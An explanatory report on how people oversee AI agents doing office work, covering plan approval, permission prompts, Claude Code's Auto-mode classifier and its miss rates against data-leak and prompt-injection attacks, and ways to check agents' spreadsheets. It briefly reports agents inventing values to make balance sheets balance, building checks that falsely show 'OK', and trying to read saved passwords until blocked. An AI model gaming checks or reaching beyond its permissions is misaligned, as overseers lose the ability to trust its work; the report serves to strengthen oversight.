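People were about equally satisfied with the finished workbooks, which had similar contents. But Kumar and colleagues compared features such as tables and expense categories and did not look for errors, so the study can't show whether approving a plan prevents mistakes. The agent also left technical details out of its plans, so reading one would not have revealed a formula that pointed to the wrong row.

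People engaged more with the questions than with the plans. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, and only two of them edited it directly, although 14 praised being able to. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such controls make people feel in charge even when they don't use them. People have to think a little to answer a question like "Which months should the budget cover?", but they can approve seven sensible-looking steps without reading them. The questions can also steer people toward whatever the agent prioritizes.

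Plan mode may add less when the request is already detailed. The nine participants who stated the most requirements at the start enjoyed working without it more. The bike-share request, for example, specified which columns to keep and what to do with duplicate rows.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) found that people easily misjudged whether to trust an agent with a plausible plan. They had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers examined how people's involvement at each stage affected their trust and the results. The agents could work well if the plan was good and people were involved in the execution where necessary.

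Approving an agent's plan may not be enough to prevent mistakes. For example, a traveler could approve a reasonable plan, such as "Find the cheapest flight, enter the traveler's details and pay", and the agent could still choose a flight on the wrong day. The traveler could catch that mistake by checking the date before the agent pays.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. People may read plans more carefully, but plans also give them more to disagree with. A user might reject a good plan because it reminded them of something they wanted to add.

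### Approving each action

A permission prompt can show details that the plan leaves out, such as the recipient of an email or the folder that a command will delete. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, a guide to a similar work agent, advises users to check the recipients, subject, content and destination before continuing. This check can stop a reminder from going to the wrong person when two contacts share a first name.

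Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests in the spring and 97% by August, according to Anthropic. These rates don't prove that people were careless, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

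Testers who had seen at least 50 approval prompts refused about 5% of the dangerous commands, compared with about 17% early in a session. This fits the idea that people learn to click yes when they are prompted repeatedly. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

The testers also had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers knew they were in an evaluation. Even if people at work caught three times as many of them, they would still miss more than half.

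Reviews of finished code show a similar pattern. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. As reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. They may have become less attentive, but the code may also have improved, or they may have learned which changes to trust.

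Many people turn off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Most of these rules let it run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Someone may therefore choose a cautious mode, grow tired of the prompts, turn them off, and end up with less protection than an automatic check would give.

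### Watching and interrupting

Instead of answering prompts, a person can let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. Experienced Claude Code users do more of this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, found that new users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes the study, gives the figures for more experienced users:

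| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions or more) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is everything Claude does in response to one message. Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from reviewing every action to stepping in when needed. People who approve each action can stop Claude by denying permission, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users' higher interruption rate therefore doesn't prove that they watched more closely. It also doesn't show whether they interrupted in time or whether Claude had made a mistake.

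Part of the increase in automatic approval may come from people learning how to turn off prompts, since Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time. People who dislike an agent may also stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

People watching an agent are more likely to catch slow mistakes than fast ones. The median Claude Code turn lasted 45 seconds, which leaves little time to read the commands and decide whether they are right. Longer turns give people more time but strain their attention. By January 2026, the longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes. In experiments between 1948 and 1950, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals became much worse at detecting them within half an hour.

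An interruption may also come too late to stop actions in other services. Mistral tells users to treat an action as done once it has reached the outside system, even if they press the stop button. A person who sees an agent start sending 40 reminders may be able to stop most of them, but the first few will already be in customers' inboxes.

### What developers do, and what carries over to office work

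The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) hardly watched their agents at all. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place in July and August 2025. All the developers used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. They described four kinds of supervision: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it worked, and reviewing the result.

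Developers put most of their effort into planning and review. They divided large jobs into small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this left little to monitor, because the agent soon finished each one. When developers did watch, they usually skimmed the agent's messages or looked for signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Two developers found it difficult to correct an agent midway, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

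Developers also adjusted their supervision to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration whose design didn't matter. An office worker might review every change to a contract but let an agent sort old photos of company parties, as long as there was a backup.

Some of the developers interviewed also took shortcuts, such as judging the work by the agent's plan and assuming the agent had followed it. Others trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject, because they had no way to judge its work.

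Seventeen interviews can't show how common these habits are, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose experienced users partly because they expected others to have more difficulty. There are several reasons to think office workers would:

- Office documents seldom come with tests.
- Developers often have software that shows every changed line and can restore the old version. An office folder may have neither.
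- Many permission prompts contain commands, which most office workers can't read. The Scale AI team member who abandoned a dashboard when Cowork asked for access through GitHub had this problem.

Office workers may be better at spotting bad requests when the approval prompt is about their own work. An accountant who can't tell what a Python command does may immediately notice that an email is addressed to the wrong supplier. The experiment with 1,053 testers doesn't measure this, since its dangerous requests were all commands. The tendency to approve requests without reading them probably applies to office tasks too, because it depends more on repetition than on the subject, but this is a guess until someone runs a similar experiment with emails and spreadsheets.

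### Letting an automatic check decide

In Auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews an action before Claude carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the process in March 2026:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project folder.
2. For other actions, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks anything doubtful.
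3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier examines the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so they can't lead it to classify a bad action as safe. At launch, it didn't receive the contents of files or web pages either, which made it harder to mislead with instructions hidden in them.

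timwei (2026), in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, gives an example from everyday use. Claude failed to upload an article to GitHub and suspected that the computer was using the wrong account. It tried to look through the saved passwords, but Auto mode blocked it. Claude then stopped and gave timwei two commands to run instead, and the upload worked.

Anthropic measured how often the quick decision alone and the full check made mistakes:

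| Test | Quick decision alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked 8.5% | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |

The second look removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, then at these rates the full check would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. The quick decision alone would stop about nine but also block roughly 850 harmless actions. If each block produced a prompt, people would soon go back to approving prompts out of habit.

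The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since improved the classifier by giving it more information about the files and places involved. It did this after Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to get past the classifier.

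There is less evidence about OpenAI's Auto-review. In a July test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt injection attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. This suggests that Auto-review stops many attacks, but the test did not measure how well it recognizes an agent's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder.

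### Asking only before destructive actions

The argument for fewer approval prompts is that people pay little attention to them. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier alone would have blocked 937 commands, and requiring the testers' approval as well would have blocked only six more.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in Auto mode. But users chose the mode, and Anthropic recommends Manual for sensitive work, so some of the gap may be due to people using Manual for riskier jobs.

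One argument against fewer prompts is that people may relax once they know something else is checking. In a 1999 flight simulation described in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, people with an automatic warning system missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people without the system missed 3%. An office worker using Auto mode might similarly assume that an agent's work is fine because nothing was blocked. Anthropic says Auto may be a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems.

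A compromise is for the agent to run routine actions on its own and ask the user only before destructive ones. It would ask before deleting a folder or emailing a customer, for example, but not before reading a file. People would see fewer prompts, and each one would be more likely to matter.

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If someone asks an agent to "clean up" a mailbox, the classifier can recognize that deleting 200 emails is risky, but it may treat the request as permission even if the user meant filing them. Asking the user before every deletion could prevent many such mistakes, but it would also produce prompts for deletions the user had clearly requested.

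Some products ask a person before taking certain actions. Cowork asks before permanently deleting files even in Skip mode, according to *Modes and Governance*, a training guide. Claude Code normally asks before certain commands that would delete critical folders, in every mode. OpenAI's agents for teams need a person's approval by default before they change anything in a connected service, according to its *Workspace agents security overview*. These rules don't require a model to guess what the user meant, but they cover only the actions the software recognizes.

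Overwriting a file is harder to guard against. Claude Code's Auto mode skips the classifier for edits inside the project folder because programmers can usually review and undo them with version control. An office worker may have no earlier version of a budget to restore, yet overwriting it looks just like the routine edits the user wanted to stop approving. A prompt before every edit would bring those approvals back, so version history is better protection.

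A prompt also has to give the user enough detail to spot a mistake. It should show the full address and attachment names before an email is sent, and the folder's location and the number of files in it before a deletion. A file count might have shown Nick Davidov that the supposedly empty photo folder was full.

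## How can finished work be checked without redoing it?

A person can check much of an agent's work by comparing it with facts from another source, such as the total on a card statement. These comparisons take minutes and cover every row, but each misses some kinds of error. Reading rows one by one can reveal any kind of error, but it is slow, and people find only about 60% of the errors in spreadsheets they inspect. A second model can help if it gets a precise list of things to check.

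Suppose an agent has entered 400 scanned receipts in a company's expense workbook, which already held earlier months' expenses. Each receipt has a row with its file name, date, supplier, amount and category, and a summary sheet totals the spending in each category.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Row count | Lost receipts | Errors within a row |
| Control total | Wrong amounts | Wrong amounts that cancel out, wrong categories |
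| Comparison with the old file | Unrequested changes to earlier months | Errors in the new rows |
| Changing one input | Hard-coded totals | Formulas that respond but calculate the wrong thing |
| Random sample | Common errors of any kind | Rare errors |
| Full check of exceptions and large amounts | Errors where they are most likely or most expensive | Errors in ordinary rows |

### Counting the rows

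If the sheet has only 397 new rows for 400 receipts, three receipts are missing. But if the agent skipped one receipt and entered another twice, there will still be 400 rows. Matching rows to receipts by file name catches both mistakes, because they should correspond one to one.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) applies the same two-way test to agents' answers about workbooks. In 39 of its 70 tasks, an answer has to include every item in a set and nothing else. In one task, Muse Spark 1.3 had to list certain tenancies from a rent workbook and left out three, one of which was hidden by a filter. Filters can hide rows from people too, so it's worth clearing them before counting.

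Counting rows doesn't detect changes inside them, and strong models alter content more often than they delete it. In the test by Laban and colleagues, missing content accounted for 22–27% of the damage that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did to documents, so a count would have missed most of it.

### Comparing the total

A person can check finished work by comparing it with a control total, a sum or count known independently. If employees paid for everything with company cards, the card statements provide one.

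Suppose the statements add up to $31,460, but the sheet adds up to $31,514. The $54 difference could mean that the agent swapped two digits, for example by entering $82 instead of $28. Swapping neighboring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, since (10a + b) − (10b + a) = 9(a − b). A multiple of nine is only a hint, because one in nine whole-dollar differences is a multiple of nine by chance.

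The total will still match if one amount is $10 too high and another is $10 too low. Separate totals for each employee make it less likely that errors will cancel out, and they narrow the search for any error. If 20 employees submitted 20 receipts each and only one employee's total is wrong, there are 20 receipts to check instead of 400.

A wrong category doesn't change the total. Sorting the rows by supplier can reveal some of these errors, such as a taxi company that appears under both "Travel" and "Meals". It won't reveal a supplier that is always in the wrong category.

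A control total has to come from outside the agent's work. If the agent calculates it from the amounts it read from the receipts, any misread amount will be in both totals. It may also be safer not to give the agent the expected total in advance. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues had agents build financial models and found that they often made balance sheets balance by inserting implausible, made-up values. An agent that knew the card total might similarly add a row for "other expenses" to close the gap. However, withholding the total also prevents the agent from using it to find its own mistakes.

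Checks that the agent builds into the workbook can be faulty too. *MBABench-2.0* found dozens of workbooks in which an overall check showed "OK" although some individual checks were broken. In one workbook, Grok 4.6 had written a formula that counted the checks showing "FAIL" and displayed "OK" if there were none. A broken check shows an error such as #VALUE! instead of "FAIL", so the formula did not count it. Counting the checks that passed and comparing that number with the total would have avoided the problem.

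### Comparing with the old file

Adding new receipts shouldn't change the earlier months. If someone kept a copy of the old workbook, a script can compare the two versions cell by cell. For example, it might show that a hotel bill from March has moved from "Travel" to "Training".

The comparison should cover formulas as well as values, because an agent can replace a formula with its current result without changing the number on the screen. If the agent has sorted the sheet, the script should match rows by file name, or it will report nearly every row as changed.

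This check can't find errors in the 400 new rows, because the old file has nothing to compare them with. It also can't show whether a change was an improvement, so someone has to look at each difference. There should be few differences if the edit changed only what it needed to.

### Changing one input

To test the summary sheet, a person can add $100 to one receipt in a copy of the workbook. The category total and the overall total should both rise by $100. If one of them stays the same, either the agent typed in a number instead of a formula or the formula leaves out that row. This test is best done on both the first and the last new row, because a formula that covers only the first 390 receipts would pass a test on the fifth receipt.

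A formula's result can change by the expected amount and still be wrong. If the cell labeled "October travel" adds up travel for the whole year, it will also rise by $100 when $100 is added to October's travel expenses.

Small changes to a workbook's inputs may not reveal every weakness. One task in *MBABench-2.0* was to forecast a company's finances over ten years and answer 130 questions about the results. Only Claude Fable 5.1, running in Cowork, answered all of them correctly, but it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year period, and its workbook broke when important inputs changed substantially. The expense workbook could be tested in a similar way by adding a receipt from next year or one in a new category.

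### What a random sample can show

Someone has to compare rows with their receipts to find most of the category errors, and a random sample of 60 rows is a reasonable start. The first 60 rows could be misleading because they might all come from one employee with unusually clear scans.

If all 60 rows are correct, the true error rate may still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, a random sample of 60 rows would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. If a random sample of n rows contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p gives approximately 3/n. Here, the limit is 3/60 = 5%, or 20 of the 400 rows.

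Samples are especially poor at finding rare errors. If 4 of the 400 rows are wrong, a sample of 60 misses all of them about 52% of the time:

(340 × 339 × 338 × 337) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.52

| Wrong rows among the 400 | Chance that a sample of 60 misses all of them | Chance that a sample of 120 misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 70% |
| 4 | 52% | 24% |
| 10 | 19% | 3% |
| 20 | 4% | Less than 0.1% |

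The sample would need 211 rows, more than half the sheet, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of four wrong rows. Sampling is much better for finding a widespread problem, such as an agent swapping the day and month in every date.

When a sample contains an error, it's worth finding the cause. If the agent read the subtotal instead of the total on a restaurant's receipt, it probably made the same mistake on other receipts from that restaurant.

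### Exceptions and large amounts

A random sample is as likely to include a $4 coffee as a $4,000 flight. If the flight is the only wrong row, a sample of 60 will miss it 85% of the time. Sorting the sheet by amount and checking the 20 largest receipts would find it with less work.

Errors are also more likely in some receipts. These might include faint scans, handwritten bills, receipts in foreign currencies, and pairs with the same supplier, date and amount.

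Suppose there are 40 exceptions in addition to the 20 largest receipts, and three of the four wrong rows are among the exceptions. Someone who checks all 60 of these receipts, plus 60 random ones from the other 340, would find 3.2 errors on average, compared with 1.2 if they checked 120 receipts chosen purely at random. The advantage would be smaller if fewer of the errors were among the exceptions.

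The agent can list the receipts it found hard to read, but it may leave out some that it guessed at. Rules applied by software also help, such as flagging every receipt in a foreign currency.

### How many errors people notice

These calculations assume that a person notices every error in the rows they check. If they noticed only 60% of those errors, the chance of finding none of the four wrong rows in a sample of 60 would rise from 52% to about 69%.

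Checking a row against its receipt by eye may work badly. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) had 195 students enter data from 30 sheets. Some students entered everything once, some also checked their entries by eye, and some entered everything twice so that mismatches would show up. Checking by eye left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than not checking.

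The gap was much smaller in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2021), where checking by eye left 2.4 times as many errors as double entry, though double entry took 45% longer. Reading the data aloud to a partner was faster than either method but left the most errors, 4.7 times as many as double entry. Double entry was the most accurate method in both studies. According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a study of clinical trials, double entry is better regardless of the clerk's skill, and whether one person enters the data twice or two people enter it once each.

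Entering all 400 receipts again would mean redoing the work, but a person can use the same method on the sample of 60. They hide the agent's amounts, type in the amounts from the receipts, and let a formula list the differences. Hiding the agent's amounts keeps them from reading a blurred $35 on a receipt as $85 because they have just seen $85 in the sheet.

Errors in formulas are harder to notice than errors in copied numbers. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets and found, on average, 60% of the errors. In a study of experienced spreadsheet developers, fewer than 10% caught three of the 14 errors, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially hard to notice because there is no wrong cell to look at. In another study, people with more spreadsheet experience inspected faster but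 found no more errors.

Real errors may also differ from the ones researchers plant. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), 33 people found roughly half of 97 errors that other people had made naturally. Two programs that flag suspicious cells found less than 1%, although such programs had found 50–80% of the planted errors in earlier studies. Most of the natural errors were mistakes in planning the calculation, so the formulas looked normal. An expense sheet with no flagged cells could therefore still contain many errors.

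People do no better with financial documents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested human reviewers on mostly Chinese reports and contracts with planted errors. The reviewers found 61% of the simple errors, such as impossible dates, but only 44% of those that required reasoning, such as a growth rate that contradicted a table elsewhere in the document.

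If two people each found 60% of the errors independently, together they would find 84% (1 − 0.4²). In practice they would probably find fewer, because people tend to miss the same difficult errors. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that groups inspecting software find 70–80% of the errors.

### A second model as checker

Two studies seem to disagree about whether a model can check another model's work. In MBABench, a model grading financial workbooks agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 ratings. But Laban and colleagues found that general methods of comparing documents, including a model judge, explained at most 25% of the variance in the researchers' own scores.

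The two figures measure different things. Yen and colleagues counted how often the judge answered a yes-or-no question correctly. Laban and colleagues measured how well a judge's 0-to-100 ratings matched the amount of damage in a document. On difficult cases, where the damaged document was about as long as the original, their best judge, GPT-5.4, had a rank correlation of 0.474 with the detailed scores. Squaring that correlation shows that the ratings explained about 22% of the variance. On the full sample, which included documents that were obviously too short or too long, the correlation was 0.634, or about 40% of the variance.

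Accuracy can also make a poor checker look good. If 4 of 400 rows are wrong, a checker that approves every row is 99% accurate but catches no errors. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by averaging the share of correct items the checker accepts and the share of errors it catches. A checker that approves everything scores 0.50, while the MBABench judge scored 0.88, so it did not reach its 92% accuracy just by approving nearly everything.

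The two judges also received very different instructions. The MBABench judge had a detailed rubric and a reference solution, and had to say where and why a workbook failed each criterion. GPT-5.4 also had a correct document for comparison, but had to summarize all the differences in one number. It often gave high ratings to documents that looked similar to the original but contained serious errors.

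The clearest evidence that instructions matter comes from Krumdick and colleagues, who tested the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without a detailed rubric. Its scores correlated with human experts' scores at 0.20 without the rubric and 0.62 with it. Even with the rubric, the judge consistently rated the agents' work too highly.

### What a good checker still misses

The GPT-5.6 Sol judge in *MBABench-2.0* is one of the most carefully tested. Experts compared 1,152 of its verdicts on agents' workbooks with their own. It was right 96.4% of the time, but it missed 11.1% of the real faults and reported a fault in 1.82% of the cases where there was none. The researchers also planted faults that were clear-cut but took some effort to spot, and the judge missed only 3.4% of those.

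If a checker did equally well on the 400 receipts and four were wrong, it would find 3.6 of them on average and raise about seven false alarms. A person could then check about 11 rows instead of 400. Reading receipts is a different task from grading workbooks, so the real rates could be better or worse.

A second model often makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is more common when both models are accurate or come from the same developer. Models used as judges also share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of Jev, a specialized judge, even when they had more time to reason.

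Double entry by two models can't catch errors that both make in the same way. Suppose each model misreads 4 of the 400 amounts. If their errors are unrelated, a script that lists the differences will nearly always expose all of them. But if both models misread the same two faint receipts in the same way, the script won't list those two errors.

Choosing a checker from another developer may reduce the overlap. It also avoids the risk that a model favors its own work. Krumdick and colleagues found signs of this bias with Sonnet 4.6, though *MBABench-2.0* found none when Fable 5.1 graded workbooks.

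The instructions for the judge in *GDP.xlsx* are a good starting point for an ordinary checking request. That judge can open the file and run code, but it can't do the task itself, and it has to link every failure to a specific part of the answer. For the receipts, the request might include these instructions:

- Start from the scans and the finished sheet, without the first agent's summary.
- Check that every receipt has one row and every row has one receipt.
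- For each row, compare the date, supplier and final amount with the receipt, and the category with the company's written rules.
- For each problem, give the cell and quote the text on the receipt.
- List rows that are impossible to verify separately.
- Report problems without changing the sheet.

The last instruction matters because a checker's objections can be wrong, and *SpreadsheetBench 2* showed that models are poor at repairing errors in existing workbooks.

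Yen and colleagues needed more than 700 hours of expert time to develop and test their judge. A company that processes receipts every month could run a much smaller test by changing ten entries in a copy of the sheet and counting how many the checker finds. The checker will probably do somewhat worse on real errors, as the MBABench-2.0 judge did.

### When to read the script instead

Reading the agent's script is a better check than sampling its output when a few rules decide what happens to many rows. Suppose the script puts every supplier with "Uber" in its name under "Travel", including meals from Uber Eats. If six of the 400 receipts are for such meals, a random sample of 60 will miss all of them about 37% of the time, but the rule is visible in a single line of the script.

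A script can also show that the agent misunderstood the request. In *MBABench-2.0*, 85% of the strongest agents' wrong workbooks resulted from misread instructions or poor professional judgment, such as paying a full monthly salary twice a month. If a company reimburses meals up to $50 a day but the script allows $50 per meal, the row count and the card total would still match, and each row would look reasonable on its own.

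People who can't program can often read the important parts of a script. *Claude Code Is Not For Code* describes a script that collected lease details for more than sixty sites, where the same rent figure appeared under seventeen names. Someone who knows about leases could check a list of those names without understanding the rest of the code. The agent can put such rules in a separate table that the script reads, so the table can't differ from what the script does.

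Reading the script doesn't help much if the model read each scan itself, because the script may contain only the amounts the model typed in, and a wrong amount looks the same as a right one. Long scripts are also hard to check by reading. Panko estimates that one person inspecting code finds 20–40% of the errors, while *Thinking is Bad* puts the figure at 40–60%. It's easier to run a long script on a few made-up receipts with known answers, such as two $40 meals on the same day. If the limit is $50 a day, the script should reimburse $50, not $80.

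## Does delegation save time once checking is counted?

Delegation can save time even after checking, but much less than you would expect from the agent's speed. In one trial and one estimate that included review time, the saving was roughly 10–30%, and both came from companies that sell AI tools. Whether a task is worth delegating depends heavily on how much harm a missed error would do.

### The cost of one delegated task

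Someone who delegates a task spends time briefing the agent and reviewing its work. They sometimes find an error and repair it, and they sometimes miss one that costs somebody time later. The average cost in minutes is:

Cost of delegating = B + V + (p × R) + (m × C)

Delegating a task saves time if briefing the agent, reviewing its work, and dealing with its errors take less time in total than doing the task oneself. The expected time spent on errors is the chance of catching an error multiplied by the time to repair it, plus the chance of missing one multiplied by the time it takes up later.

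Here is the calculation for a task that takes 90 minutes by hand. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the cost | If a missed error costs 600 minutes | If it costs 3,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 10 | 10 |
| Review | 15 | 15 |
| Repairs (30% × 30 minutes) | 9 | 9 |
| Missed errors (3% × cost) | 18 | 90 |
| Total for delegating | 52 | 124 |
| Doing it by hand | 90 | 90 |

The agent is equally reliable in both columns, but delegation saves 38 minutes in the first and loses 34 in the second. The first might be an internal report in which a wrong figure wastes ten hours of colleagues' time, and the second a contract in which a wrong price wastes fifty hours. Delegation breaks even when an error wastes about 1,870 minutes, or 31 hours (56 / 0.03).

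This comparison treats the person's own work as perfect. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) instead counts only the errors that delegation lets through beyond those the person would have made. If the person would make an undetected error 1% of the time, doing the task in the second column by hand would take 120 minutes on average (90 + 1% × 3,000), almost the same as delegating it.

Experience is a poor guide to these averages. In the invented example, 97 of every 100 delegated tasks take less than an hour, including any repair. Someone could delegate the contract work for months and feel sure it was saving time, even though the occasional missed error more than cancels the gain. A colleague or client may also be the one who has to deal with that error.

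### How much checking is worthwhile

More review can make delegation worthwhile for the task in the example that was faster to do by hand. The first 15 minutes of review catch ten of every eleven errors. If another 15 minutes caught the same share of the remaining errors, the average total time with delegation would fall from 124 minutes to 58. If they caught only half, it would be about 94 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task by hand. The second result is probably more realistic, because errors that survive a first review tend to be harder to find.

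In Lijo's mathematical model, the right amount of checking depends on the agent's error rate. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if nobody finds it. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of the agent's drafts contain an error. Above that level, each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the best checking time by about 11.5 minutes.

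A better agent may therefore make the work faster without making it more accurate. As the agent improves, a sensible person checks less, so the share of finished drafts with a missed error stays at about 0.85%. Accuracy improves only once the agent is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is that reliable at one kind of task would take 352 checked drafts in a row without an error, or nearly seven years of weekly reports.

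Trusting the agent too much can lose more time than it saves. In the same example, someone who believes an agent makes a tenth of the errors it really makes could spend about 12 minutes less on each task. If the agent's true error rate is above 8.5%, the extra missed errors would turn this saving into an average loss of 33.5 minutes.

Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, which checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The reviewers caught every wrong figure when their instructions gave the true error rate. When the instructions gave a rate ten times too low, a reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs. This experiment did not test people, but one with consultants found a similar pattern. On a task chosen because the AI model handled it badly, consultants who used the model worked faster than those without it, but were 19 percentage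 points less likely to be right. Lijo cautions that they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment had no consequences for them.

### What timing studies have found

When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of professional tasks, it said that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The estimate in the GDPval paper is much lower because it includes the time an expert spends reviewing every output and redoing the ones that fail. Lijo reports that with GPT-5, the whole process was 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as the expert working alone, which saves about 11–28% of the expert's time.

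GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models should leave less to redo. But Lijo calculates that review time alone limits the speedup to 3.6 times, even if every output is perfect. A task that takes 90 minutes by hand would still take 25 minutes to review. A larger speedup would require work that is faster to check.

The closest experiment to office work comes from Figma, which makes design software and tested its own AI tool, Figma Make. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 50 designers and 50 product managers access to the tool. It changes a design in response to written requests. Everyone had to make the same three changes to a social media app:

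1. Convert it to dark mode.
2. Add an item to a menu.
3. Create a panel that opens when someone clicks on the comments icon.

The timer stopped only when a moderator had confirmed that the result matched a picture of the finished design, so the times include corrections and a check. Among people who completed the tasks, those with the tool were about 20% faster. Most of the gain came from the product managers, who saved time on the simpler tasks. Designers saved time only on the most complex task, and their overall saving was not statistically significant.

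Checking was unusually easy in this trial because everyone had a picture of the right answer, which a manager reviewing a budget wouldn't have. The 20% figure also leaves out people who didn't finish, so it could be too high if the tool caused some of them to fail.

Studies that leave out the time people spend checking the AI's work report much larger savings. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully. That figure compares the agent's running time with a person's working time, and excludes briefing and review. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that Claude cut the time for a typical task by about 80%, comparing Claude's estimate of how long each task would take a person with the length of the conversation. This excludes the time people spend checking or refining the result, as MIT Sloan Management Review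 Middle East notes in *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*.

The savings look smaller still across everyday work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports an average time saving of 1.9% across 156 work activities. The largest saving, 11.8%, was for problem-solving and data analysis, which coding agents are well suited to. The study covers generative AI in general, so people who hand whole tasks to an agent may save more.

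### Why people's impressions are unreliable

When Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals, 86% of those in the general workforce said AI saves them time at work, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Some scientists in the same interviews disagreed. One mathematician, quoted by Winsome Marketing, said that after verifying the output "it basically ends up being the same time".

Such impressions can be very wrong. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a trial in which 16 experienced developers, working on projects they knew well, expected AI to make them 20–24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. The tools dated from early 2025, so this is weak evidence that current agents slow people down. But people may still misjudge their savings, because they remember how quickly the draft appeared and forget the time they spent correcting it.

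Even this trial couldn't show which tasks to delegate, because developers did each of its 246 programming tasks either with AI or without it, not both. Lijo's reanalysis found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

People can get better evidence about their own work by timing a recurring task with and without an agent. For example, they could toss a coin each week to decide whether to delegate a report, and count briefing, review and repairs as part of the time it takes. To find missed errors, a colleague could check the finished reports without knowing who or what produced them.

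### What companies reported

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) presents 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the results don't represent the whole economy. The companies are also Anthropic's customers, so they would not include businesses that tried Claude and gave up.

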